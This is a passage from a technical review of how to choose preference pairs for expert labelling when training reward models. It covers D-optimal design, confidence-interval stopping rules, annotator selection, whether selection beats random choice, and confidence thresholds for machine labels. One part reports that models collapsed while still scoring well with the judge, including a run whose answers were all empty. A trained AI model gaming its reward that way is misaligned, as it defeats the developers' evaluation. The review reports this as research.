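As before, $p$ is the predicted chance that the judge picks A, and $d$ is the difference between the two embeddings. The first factor, $p(1-p)$, is largest for close pairs, falling from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. The second, $d\,d^\top$, is larger for answers that differ a lot, and such answers often have a wide margin. With only one feature, the margin would be proportional to $d$, so the information would be proportional to the squared margin times $p(1-p)$.

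| Margin | Predicted chance of A | Relative information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

In this simplified case, the most informative pair to label has a margin of about 2.4. Labelling a pair with no margin gives no information because its two answers are the same on the only feature. Real embeddings have thousands of features, so two answers can differ greatly and still have equal rewards, and a label for such a pair is very informative. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons that combine moderate differences in reward with wide coverage of the embedding space.

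D-optimal design achieves that coverage by adding up the information from all the pairs in a batch and maximising the determinant of the total. This number is large only if the labels cover every direction, so near-duplicate pairs add little to it. Suppose there are two independent features and each label gives one unit of information about one of them. Ten labels on the same feature give a determinant of 10 × 0 = 0, nine on one and one on the other give 9 × 1 = 9, and five on each give 5 × 5 = 25.

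Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on Anthropic's public datasets of helpful and harmless answers, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how well the resulting reward models ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and how good the top-ranked answer was. D-optimal design and a variant that also counts the information from earlier batches gave the best and most stable results, beating the smallest-margin rule, a batch version of BALD, and a rule that picks the pairs with the widest margins. The widest-margin rule is also the last step of the selection method in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026).

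However, the labels in this experiment came from existing reward models, which score every pair by the same standard, while experts disagree with each other and vary in how well they know a subject. The rules could rank differently with real experts. The last-layer calculation is also an approximation when the rest of the network changes during training, and Liu and colleagues note in their survey that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are.

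In the experiment, all eight rules also led to faster learning when the judge could compare answers to different prompts. This gain may be hard to repeat with people. A reward model can make such comparisons easily, but a doctor would find it much harder to say whether an answer about a drug interaction is better than an answer about a broken wrist.

### Stopping once the better answer is clear

D-optimal design aims to determine all the weights precisely, which is more than a developer needs in order to know which answer is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule that stops buying labels for a pair once its outcome is clear. It calculates a confidence interval for each margin, meaning a range that very probably contains the true value, and buys the pair with the highest

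$$\text{score} = w - |r_A - r_B|$$

where $w$ is half the width of the interval. The score is positive as long as the interval includes zero, which means that either answer could still be the better one. Three invented pairs show how this differs from simpler rules.

| Pair | Estimated margin | $w$ | Confidence interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tax answers | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 5.5 | −0.5 |
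| Two contract clauses | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Two drug answers | 1 | 2 | −1 to 3 | 1 |

The widest-interval rule would select the tax answers, although it is already clear which one is better. The smallest-margin rule would select the contract clauses, which are nearly tied. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the drug answers, where the reward model's estimate is uncertain and still some way from settling which answer is better.

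Zhao and Jun calculate how many labels this can save when every pair depends on a different feature. Suppose 99 of 100 such pairs have a true margin of 1 and the other has a true margin of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rule based on interval width needs about 10,000 labels to settle them all, because it keeps spreading labels evenly over the pairs. The new rule needs about 200, because it drops the easy pairs early and concentrates on the hard one. Real pairs share many features, so a label for one also helps with others, and the difference would usually be smaller.

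They also prove that, with high probability, a more complex algorithm built on the same idea identifies the better answer in every pair. Their bound on the number of labels it needs depends on how difficult those particular pairs are, whereas earlier guarantees for this problem covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun also show that no equally reliable method can do much better. If no true margin is larger than 4, the main term in their bound is at most about seven times the theoretical minimum, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

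The guarantee is hard to use in an expert labelling project. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that no pair is exactly tied, and that a developer can ask about the same pair repeatedly and get independent answers. The algorithm also buys two labels instead of one at each purchase in its main phase, because the proof needs labels whose results did not affect which pairs were chosen.

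The goal of getting every pair right also gives a pair with a true margin of 0.01 as much weight as one with a margin of 2, although misranking two nearly equal answers does little harm in training. When only near-ties remain unsettled, the rule keeps selecting them for labelling, and they are the most ambiguous pairs in the pool.

The simple rule nevertheless did well on people's actual choices. Zhao and Jun tested it on Anthropic's data with a frozen language model and batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on the pairs it picked predicted unseen choices more accurately than those trained using five other rules. They were also better at picking the best of eight answers, as judged by two larger reward models. But the rule's lead over D-optimal design was small, and not all of the differences were statistically clear.

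### Batches and the cold start

These rules would work best if the developer retrained the reward model after every label, but experts cannot wait for that. At two minutes a pair, a batch of 320 keeps one expert busy for almost 11 hours, or ten experts for just over an hour. Smaller batches let the developer use new labels sooner when choosing the next pairs. Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125 to 1,000 and found that D-optimal design did better with the smaller ones. Because they used fixed embeddings, retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes. In a set-up like theirs, the experts' schedule rather than computing time limits how small a batch can be.

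Researchers call the problem of choosing the first batch the cold start. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes from earlier statistical work that the best pairs to compare depend on the true rewards, but the developer is buying labels because those rewards are unknown. An untrained reward model's margins are close to meaningless, so choosing by margin at this stage is little better than guessing. Melo and colleagues started with 320 labelled pairs before using their rule to choose more.

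Zhao and Jun's results suggest that a developer should choose varied pairs first and close calls later. In their experiment, D-optimal design did well early but improved slowly after that, while the smallest-margin rule started slowly and caught up. Their own rule did well at both stages because $w$ is large for unfamiliar pairs at the start, and the margin matters more as the intervals shrink. BAL-PM makes a similar shift automatically, because its bonus for unusual prompts loses influence as the selected prompts cover more of the pool.

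Starting with an existing reward model shortens the cold start, because its margins are somewhat informative from the beginning. However, the model still has the mistakes it learned from its earlier labels, such as a bias towards long answers. Including some randomly chosen pairs in the early batches would give the developer a chance to notice these mistakes.

### Choosing the annotator together with the pair

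All the rules so far treat experts as interchangeable, but a cardiologist's label is worth more on a question about heart failure than on one about skin cancer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore choose the pair and the annotator in one step. They sort prompts into subjects and give each annotator a separate reliability number $b$ for each subject. As in the extension of the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, this number multiplies the margin, so the Fisher information of a label becomes

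$$I = b^2\,p(1-p)\,d\,d^\top, \qquad p = \sigma\big(b\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

The method then uses D-optimal design to pick the pair and annotator that together add most to the determinant. The table compares two annotators on pairs with the same $d$ but different margins.

| Margin | Information if $b = 2$ | Information if $b = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
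| 4 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

On the closest pairs, one label from the reliable annotator provides as much information as 16 from the less reliable one. At a margin of 2 their labels are almost equally informative, and at a margin of 4 the less reliable annotator's labels are more informative. At a margin that wide, the reliable annotator will almost certainly pick A, so the label reveals little about how much better A is. The less reliable annotator makes more mistakes when the margin is narrow, so how often they make mistakes indicates how wide the margin is.

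This is a reason to send pairs with a small predicted margin to the best-qualified expert. It doesn't justify sending the other pairs to the least qualified, because the calculation assumes that the predicted margin is correct. If the reward model predicts a large margin in favour of the worse response, a reliable annotator is more likely than an unreliable one to catch the error.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, choosing both the pair and the annotator gives more precise reward estimates than choosing only one. They also report better reward estimates and better selection of answers on several datasets, including PRISM. The proof assumes that the annotators' reliability is known. In practice, a developer has to estimate it from earlier labels, as the researchers did with PRISM, which records who made each choice. These estimates would be much rougher for a panel of five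 specialists who have each labelled only a few pairs per subject.

The method also assumes a fixed number of labels rather than a fixed amount of money. A label from a $400-an-hour lawyer counts the same as one from a $16-an-hour crowd worker, so a developer using both would have to divide the information from each label by its price before comparing them.

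## Whether selecting by uncertainty beats selecting at random

Choosing pairs at random covers the whole pool and requires no estimate of uncertainty, so a selection rule is only worth using if it does better. BAL-PM did, needing 33% fewer labels on the Reddit summaries, but studies from 2026 disagree on whether such savings are typical. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) matched a conventional training method using less than a tenth as many labels, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* found almost no gain over choosing at random. The table compares these two experiments with two others.

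| Study | Pairs selected | Source of labels | What the labels trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | From 16 answers to a prompt, the two on which a reward model's heads disagree most | A reward model standing in for people | A reward model and a language model, updated together | Fewer than 20,000 labels matched 200,000 |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Prompts with the least predictable answers, then pairs with the widest margins | Reward models and GPT-5 models | A language model, with DPO | No consistent gain |
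| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | From 30 answers to a prompt, two with a wide predicted gap | A language model | A language model, with DPO, and separately a reward model | One-sixth of the labels was enough for the language model |
| Zhou and Biyik | Clips of simulated movement with the most expected information | A simulator, and crowd workers in one test | A reward model | Clear gain for three of five methods, none with crowd labels |

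### A tenfold saving and where it came from

Asghari's team trained a version of Gemma, Google's open language model, with nine billion parameters. In the conventional method, which they call offline, the original language model writes all the answers. A reward model then learns from the labels, and only after that does the language model start to improve. The team's own method updates both models after every 64 labels:

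1. The language model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. A reward model with 100 heads predicts the outcome of all 120 possible pairs for each prompt.
3. The pair on which the predictions vary most goes to the labeller.
4. The reward model learns from the 64 new labels, and the language model learns from the updated reward model.

One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label for it would have been useless for training the reward model. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." Every prompt gets one label, and the rule only chooses which two answers to compare, so a developer whose pairs are already fixed cannot get the same benefit.

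The tenfold saving combines the effects of this rule and continuous updating. The team also ran a version that updates continuously but compares two of the 16 answers at random. They plot its results but quantify only the combined saving. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review from The Weekly Salt, reports that continuous updating with random pairs improves on the offline method but does not match the combined method. Selection therefore explains only part of the saving, and a developer who adds it to an otherwise unchanged offline process should expect much less than a factor of ten.

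A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices instead of people. It scored both answers, converted the difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and drew a choice at random with that probability. The reward model being trained used the same formula, so it matched the way the labels were generated exactly, which it could not do with a real expert's labels. The Gemini-based model's scores also determined how often the trained language model's answers beat the original's. If those scores were biased, for example towards long answers, a method that learned the bias faster would have scored higher.

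Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels with their method would match a billion with the offline one, a 1,000-fold saving. They fitted a curve to the results of each method:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

Here $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for their method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, a million labels with their method would match about 230 million with the offline one, instead of a billion. We can't tell from the experiment which ratio is right, because a billion is 5,000 times the number of labels the team used to train the offline method.

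### The same method with and without selection

Zhou and Biyik ran a cleaner test that changed only the choice of pairs. For each of five ways of estimating uncertainty, they compared selected pairs with random ones on 12 simulated control tasks. Each reward model started with eight labels and received 60 more during the test, and 5% to 15% of the labels were deliberately wrong. The table shows how much selecting pairs by expected information, rather than at random, improved a score for how quickly the reward model learned to predict unseen choices.

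| Estimate of uncertainty | Gain from selection | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | Yes |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the trained weights) | 0.04 | Yes |
| Sampling of last-layer weights | 0.03 | Yes |
| Zhou and Biyik's own method | 0.01 | No |
| Dropout | −0.02 | No |

The ensemble gained most from selection, but Zhou and Biyik's method with random pairs still scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with selected pairs. A developer using an ensemble would have gained more from a better reward model than from a better choice of pairs.

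The selection rule mattered too. When they selected by disagreement, much as Asghari's team did, or by total uncertainty, neither of the two best methods beat random choice. The studies may therefore conflict partly because their uncertainty estimates differ in quality. *RewardUQ* notes that most studies estimate uncertainty in a single way and start from a general-purpose language model instead of an existing reward model. A rule that fails in such a study might work with better estimates.

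### Wide margins among one model's own answers

*Random Is Hard to Beat* collected labels on a language model's latest answers as the model trained, as Asghari's team did. The paper suggests that selection added little because these answers are already informative, so a random pair teaches the model almost as much as a selected one. This cannot be the whole explanation, since selecting from a model's latest answers did help in the DeepMind experiment.

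A bigger difference is in the selection rules. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested only one, which keeps the prompts on which the language model's answers are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the widest margins. Neither step measures how much a reward model has left to learn. A request for a poem has unpredictable answers even when every judge would prefer the same poem, and a wide margin means the model already strongly favours one answer.

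The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and repeated each run three times. The table gives some of the results. The win rate is measured against the same model before this training, and the change in capability is the average change on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model, task and judge | Random: win rate | Random: capability | Selected: win rate | Selected: capability |
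|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 54.9% | −9.55 | 75.9% | +0.06 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 78.9% | −12.35 | 97.4% | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions, DeBERTa | 80.7% | +1.11 | 43.9% | −9.42 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | +0.48 | 66.4% | +0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions, GPT-5 | 54.7% | +0.09 | 49.0% | +0.05 |

In the first two rows, selection appears to have prevented a collapse, in which a model learns to score well with the judge but loses its other abilities. In one collapsed run of Gemma-2B, every sampled answer was empty by step 500, yet the Beaver reward model still scored the model above its earlier version more than 70% of the time. But results varied widely between runs, and one collapsed run out of three is enough to produce an average like −9.55, so the runs with selection may have avoided collapse by chance.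 In the third row, the model collapsed with selection and not with random choice.

No model collapsed when a GPT-5 model was the judge, so better labels seem to protect against collapse more dependably than selection does. Random choice gave the higher win rate in all six comparisons with GPT-5 judges. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with selection, compared with nine seconds with random choice.

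These results are good evidence against this rule for small models. They provide little evidence about BALD, BAL-PM or D-optimal design, and the researchers leave open what would happen with models of 70 billion parameters or more.

### Near-ties and wide gaps

Wide margins worked much better in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which had 30 language models answer every prompt. The pool therefore contained both excellent and very poor answers, a wider range than one model usually produces. Two new rules look for pairs in which one answer may be far better than the other:

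- DeltaUCB compares the top of one answer's confidence interval with the bottom of the other's, and picks the pair with the largest difference.
- DRTS (double reverse Thompson sampling) draws two random sets of rewards that fit the reward model's uncertainty. It takes the best answer according to one set and the worst according to the other.

Suppose the reward model estimates a reward between 2.5 and 3.5 for answer A, between 1 and 4 for answer B, and between −1 and 0 for answer C. A rule that selects the pair with the most uncertain outcome picks A and B, since either could be better. DeltaUCB picks B and C, because B's reward could exceed C's by as much as 5. DRTS picks C together with either A or B.

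The researchers used each rule to build a dataset from the same prompts, then trained a language model and a separate reward model on each dataset. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1. The language model's score is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's comes from RewardBench 2.

| Choice of pairs | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
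| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Wide gap, DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Wide gap, DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a small and a large Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for language models and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain outcome gave a worse language model than random choice and a reward model of about the same quality. Both wide-gap rules gave better language models and reward models than random choice.

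The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by a wide-gap rule than with 60,000 random ones. More than half of DRTS's lead over random choice comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. The saving was also much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset. That is a third fewer labels, close to what BAL-PM saved.

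Pairs with wide gaps worked well even though, under the Bradley–Terry loss, a label that confirms a wide margin changes a reward model very little. The researchers used one reward model to choose the pairs and then trained new models on the finished dataset, so the new models had not yet learned the gaps that the first model predicted. A developer who keeps training the same reward model would gain less from such pairs.

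The pairs in the last row of the table had no labels. The researchers assumed that an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model was better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the resulting language model scored highest of all. If a language model needs wide gaps between the two answers, a developer may be able to create them without paying an expert. But the reward model trained on the same pairs did far worse than one trained on random pairs, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety.

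### Why hard pairs can harm a language model

Near-ties appear to be a particular problem for DPO. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, sorted the pairs in a public dataset by the difference between language models' ratings of the two answers. They trained models on 5,000 pairs with small, medium or large differences, and the models did worse as the difference shrank. The ratings differ by less than one point in about half of the pairs in the two datasets they examined.

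Choosing pairs with uncertain outcomes hurt the language model in *ActiveUltraFeedback* but not the reward model. This may be because DPO trains the language model to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. When the two answers are nearly identical, training can make both less probable. A reward model only scores answers, so it cannot fail in this way.

Pang and colleagues got better results by using DPO on the easier pairs and then training the model to imitate the chosen answer in the closest ones. They present this as a reason to keep near-ties in the data, but it is a weak reason to pay experts to label them, because imitating the other answer would probably work almost as well.

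Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty differently. They trained models on half of a dataset and calculated the loss on each pair in the other half. The loss is higher than for a tie only when the model favours the answer the label rejects. Their hardest pairs therefore include many whose labels contradict the model's prediction, and a correct expert label should be most valuable for these pairs.

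Including the hardest pairs nevertheless lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Wrong labels do not seem to be the main cause, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. The researchers argue that these pairs are too difficult for the model. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, so the problem may be smaller for the much larger models that developers now train. In any case, the filter does not reduce labelling costs, because the developer must have a pair labelled before calculating its loss.

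The ranking of the selection rules can also reverse depending on what the labels are for. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) got its best results from double Thompson sampling, which draws two random sets of rewards and compares the best answer under each. In that experiment, only the reward model learned from the labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the same rule did worse than random choice for both the language model (+0.023) and the reward model (+0.224). It found good answers, but pairs of good answers differed too little for the new models to learn from.

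A better reward model does not always produce a better final system. In Zhou and Biyik's control tasks, some reward models predicted choices clearly better than others, but the behaviour trained with each was about equally good.

### Choices made by people

When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated labels with choices from crowd workers, selection did not beat random choice for any of the five methods. None of the reward models predicted the workers' choices well, which the researchers attributed to workers having different preferences. If they are right, the selection rules may have used labels on disagreements that no single reward function can explain.

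Other tests with human choices were more favourable. BAL-PM showed a saving and Zhao and Jun's rule had a small lead, but both results came from choices people had made before the experiments. An expert who receives only difficult pairs may work more slowly or make more mistakes than one who sees a normal mixture. None of these studies paid experts to judge the pairs a rule had selected, so the size of the saving with real experts is unknown.

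### Fewer labels at a higher price

A rule that halves the number of labels halves the cost only if the selected pairs cost the same to judge as random ones. The table uses the earlier example of three lawyers who each charge $400 an hour. The figures for time and the share of pairs that pass quality checks are invented.

| Choice of pairs | Usable pairs needed | Minutes per judgement | Share kept | Total cost |
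|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 2 | 60% | $66,700 |
| Selected, equally quick to judge | 500 | 2 | 60% | $33,300 |
| Selected, twice as slow | 500 | 4 | 60% | $66,700 |
| Selected, twice as slow and more often discarded | 500 | 4 | 45% | $88,900 |

If selected pairs take twice as long to judge as random ones, labelling half as many saves no expert time. If experts also disagree about them more often and the developer discards more of them, selection costs more than random choice. A rule that cuts the number of labels by 33%, as BAL-PM did, saves no expert time once the selected pairs take about 50% longer to judge. A rule that cuts it by five-sixths saves time until the selected pairs take six times as long.

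The type of pair therefore affects the cost of labelling as well as the training. An expert can probably judge a pair quickly when one answer is much better, but may need to read both answers closely when they are nearly equal. None of the four studies in the first table measured judging time for selected and random pairs. A developer can easily measure it by mixing both kinds in the first batch and recording how long each pair takes.

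A twentyfold increase in computing time is a good reason to avoid selection when a machine supplies the labels, but it hardly matters when a lawyer does. The selection rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* added 172 seconds per cycle on one graphics processor. Even at $10 an hour for the processor, that is less than 50 cents, compared with $67 for a single pair labelled by the lawyers. Generating many candidate answers for every prompt can cost more, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports that its savings are mainly in labels, not computing.

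Testing whether selection works also costs money. If a reward model is right on 75% of a test set of 400 expert-labelled pairs, chance can move that figure by about four percentage points either way. Testing both reward models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the developer could still spend $27,000 on the test set and miss a small advantage for selection.

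## Skipping obvious pairs: when a confident machine label is good enough

Developers usually identify obvious pairs with a confidence threshold. For example, a developer might skip a pair if the reward model gives one answer at least a 95% chance of being preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that means the two answers' reward scores differ by about 2.9 or more. An expert labels every pair below the threshold. The developer either drops the skipped pairs from the training data or accepts the machine labels for them.

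### Dropping a pair or accepting its machine label

Dropping the easy pairs adds no wrong labels, but it leaves a dataset of close calls. This gives a new reward model few examples of a good answer next to a clearly bad one, even though such pairs worked well in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Accepting the machine labels keeps the easy pairs, but a wrong machine label then counts as much as a correct expert label. Developers may also drop pairs that are too hard. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators discarded pairs when they could not tell which answer was better.

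If a reward model trains on its own labels, it also becomes more confident without learning anything new. When it scores answer A 2 points above answer B, it gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. A label for A pushes this margin up by 0.12, and a label for B pushes it down by 0.88. If the prediction is well calibrated, experts choose A 88% of the time and the changes cancel out on average, because 0.88 × 0.12 equals 0.12 × 0.88. The machine label is always A, so it always widens the margin. A developer can avoid this by recording the label as "88% A" instead of "A", which leaves the margin unchanged.

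### Errors among the skipped pairs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, accepts machine labels for 6,000 and sends the other 4,000 to experts, who get 5% of them wrong. The developer believes the machine labels are equally accurate, but their error rate could be 15%.

| Pairs | Wrong labels if the machine errs on 5% | Wrong labels if it errs on 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 skipped | 300 | 900 |
| 4,000 labelled by experts | 200 | 200 |
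| All 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 1,100 (11%) |

The overall label error rate is

$$e = s\,e_m + (1-s)\,e_x$$

where $s$ is the share of pairs skipped, $e_m$ is the error rate of the machine labels and $e_x$ is that of the expert labels. The experts' work gives no information about $e_m$, because they see only pairs below the threshold. Their 4,000 labels would be the same if the machine were wrong on half of the skipped pairs. The developer could assume that the reward model's confidence is accurate, but that is the assumption in doubt.

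Experts therefore have to label a random sample of the skipped pairs. If they check only the least confident ones, they will miss the model's confident mistakes. They should also label without seeing the machine's answer, since *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to defer to a machine's suggestion.

At $67 a pair, skipping 6,000 pairs saves about $400,000, and having experts check 200 of them costs about $13,000. Experts make mistakes too, so they would disagree with about 19 of the 200 machine labels if 5% of those labels were wrong, and with about 37 if 15% were. These figures assume the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. If both favour long answers, the check will underestimate the error rate.

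A developer who already has a random test set of 400 expert-labelled pairs may not need a separate sample, because about 240 of those pairs would lie above the threshold.

### Setting the threshold from a sample

An error rate of 15% among confident labels is realistic. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) used GPT-4o's labels for three kinds of text and its stated confidence in each label. One rule they tested accepted every label with a stated confidence above 90% and used expert labels for the rest. If the stated confidence had been accurate, fewer than 10% of the accepted labels would have been wrong.

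| Task | Share of texts with a machine label | Errors in the whole dataset | Errors among the machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of articles | 18% | 3.0% | 17% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 63% | 10.1% | 16% |
| Misinformation | 50% | 7.1% | 14% |

Their own method starts with a random sample that experts label. For each possible threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the share of wrong labels that the threshold would let into the dataset. It then picks the threshold that skips the most items while keeping this bound below a limit the developer sets. With a limit of 5%, the method saved 14% to 28% of the expert labels on these tasks. A better-calibrated model would probably save more.

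In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found the same overconfidence in language models used to judge preference pairs. On the Reddit summaries, they wanted the accepted labels to match people's choices at least 90% of the time. They accepted every GPT-4 label with a confidence of at least 90%, but met this target in only 42% of 1,000 trials. On chatbot answers, with the target and threshold both set at 85%, they met the target in 0.1% of trials.

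Jung and colleagues instead used 500 human labels to set the threshold, with an allowance for chance. This method met both targets in about 91% of trials, and machines labelled 56% of the summary pairs and 63% of the chatbot pairs. When they dropped the allowance and used the threshold at which the 500 labels only just met the target, GPT-4 met that target in about half of the trials.

The pairs left for people were also more ambiguous. On the chatbot answers, an average of 82% of annotators agreed with the majority on these pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs the machines labelled. An expert label on a pair below the threshold may therefore be less reliable than one on a typical pair.

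A threshold may stop working when the pairs change. Jung and colleagues set one on answers from some chatbots, and it still worked on answers from others. A change of subject could be a harder test. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence did not test whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. A developer who adds tax questions to a pool of medical ones should therefore check the threshold on a new sample.

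Developers can also put a second, more expensive model between the cheap one and the experts. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two thresholds to do this, and cut labelling costs by 79% on a set of mathematics problems while keeping the error rate below 5%. Those problems have definite answers, so the savings on preference labels could be smaller.

### Active queries with machine labels

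Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, applied the threshold rule while training a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used DPO, which calculates an answer's reward from the language model itself, based on how much more probable training has made that answer. When the margin between two answers' rewards was below the threshold, they took the label from an existing dataset of about 62,000 pairs. Otherwise they used the model's own choice as the label.

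The table gives the average score on six standard benchmarks and the score on one of them, a school mathematics test. Before this training, the model scored 57.3 on average and 27.9 in mathematics.

| Threshold (margin) | Predicted chance at the threshold | Labels looked up | Average score | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 16,000 | 58.1 | 20.4 |
| 1.3 | 79% | 24,000 | 58.6 | 24.4 |
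| 1.5 | 82% | 32,000 | 59.0 | 28.5 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 43,000 | 58.8 | 29.3 |
| No skipping | – | 62,000 | 58.7 | 29.7 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the model did slightly better than ordinary DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO had reached 58.6 after 35,700 labels, so stopping it early would have saved almost as many. The small lead also depends on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Averaged over the other five, the model trained with skipping scored 61.7 and the one trained on all the labels scored 62.0.

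Ji and colleagues also tried dropping the confident pairs, but the average score was only about 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, so accepting machine labels worked better here. With a threshold of 1.0, dropping the pairs required 40,000 labels, while accepting the machine labels required 16,000. Machine labels widen margins, so more of the later pairs pass the threshold and fewer need labelling. This saving came with a drop in the mathematics score to well below where it started.

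Ji and colleagues prove their guarantee for a different rule, which requests a label when a pair is unlike those already labelled and discards the pair otherwise. Under that rule, the number of labels needed stays bounded however many pairs arrive. They say the analysis does not carry over to the version they tested on a language model, which uses only the margin.

### A small evaluator that labels the rest

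Another approach uses no threshold. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator on 1,700 judgements from a GPT model standing in for the expert, then used the evaluator to label about 15,000 preference pairs. The experiment shows that a small set of labels can be used to produce a much larger one, but not how well this works with human experts.

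Llama-2 7B, the model being trained, wrote four answers to each prompt. GPT scored some of these answers individually from 0 to 5 and gave reasons. An evaluator trained on these scores then rated the remaining answers. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to each prompt became a preference pair. Choosing the two extremes makes the evaluator's task easier, because mixing up the two middle answers doesn't make the label wrong.

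With the best method for choosing which answers to score, training on these pairs raised the language model's performance on three benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Using the 1,700 scores directly, without an evaluator, raised it by less than 0.1 points. More scores did not reliably help. With 4,800 scores, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 1.3 points to 0.8, even though the evaluator had become more accurate. Results varied enough between runs that this drop could be due to chance. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, results got worse as the evaluator labelled more prompts for which GPT had scored no answers.

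### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested whether the pairs below a confidence threshold are the ones that benefit from a stronger judge. Their reward model, trained on 6,766 pairs, takes both answers as input, predicts the margin between them, and measures how far the pair lies from its training data. They sent the pairs with the highest model uncertainty to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it answers, and compared this with sending the same number of random pairs.

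The table shows how often the final label was correct on RewardBench and RM-Bench. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content without being biased by differences in style.

| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench: uncertain pairs | RewardBench: random pairs | RM-Bench: uncertain pairs | RM-Bench: random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
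| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| About 25% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Uncertain pairs took the judge longer. With about a quarter of RewardBench sent to the judge, the evaluation took 540 seconds for uncertain pairs and 361 for random ones. Selecting uncertain pairs was still faster for similar accuracy, reaching 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

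Here a language model judges the pairs in place of an expert, and Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people instead. The benefit would depend on how much better the experts are than the reward model on those pairs. If the pairs are ambiguous rather than unfamiliar, an expert label may add little.

Skipping the judge on confident pairs reduced accuracy much more on RM-Bench than on RewardBench. On RewardBench, keeping the reward model's labels for the most certain 57% of pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points compared with having the judge label every pair. On RM-Bench, doing the same for 56% of pairs lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, so the reward model was roughly 11 points less accurate than the judge on those pairs. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

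### Confident mistakes

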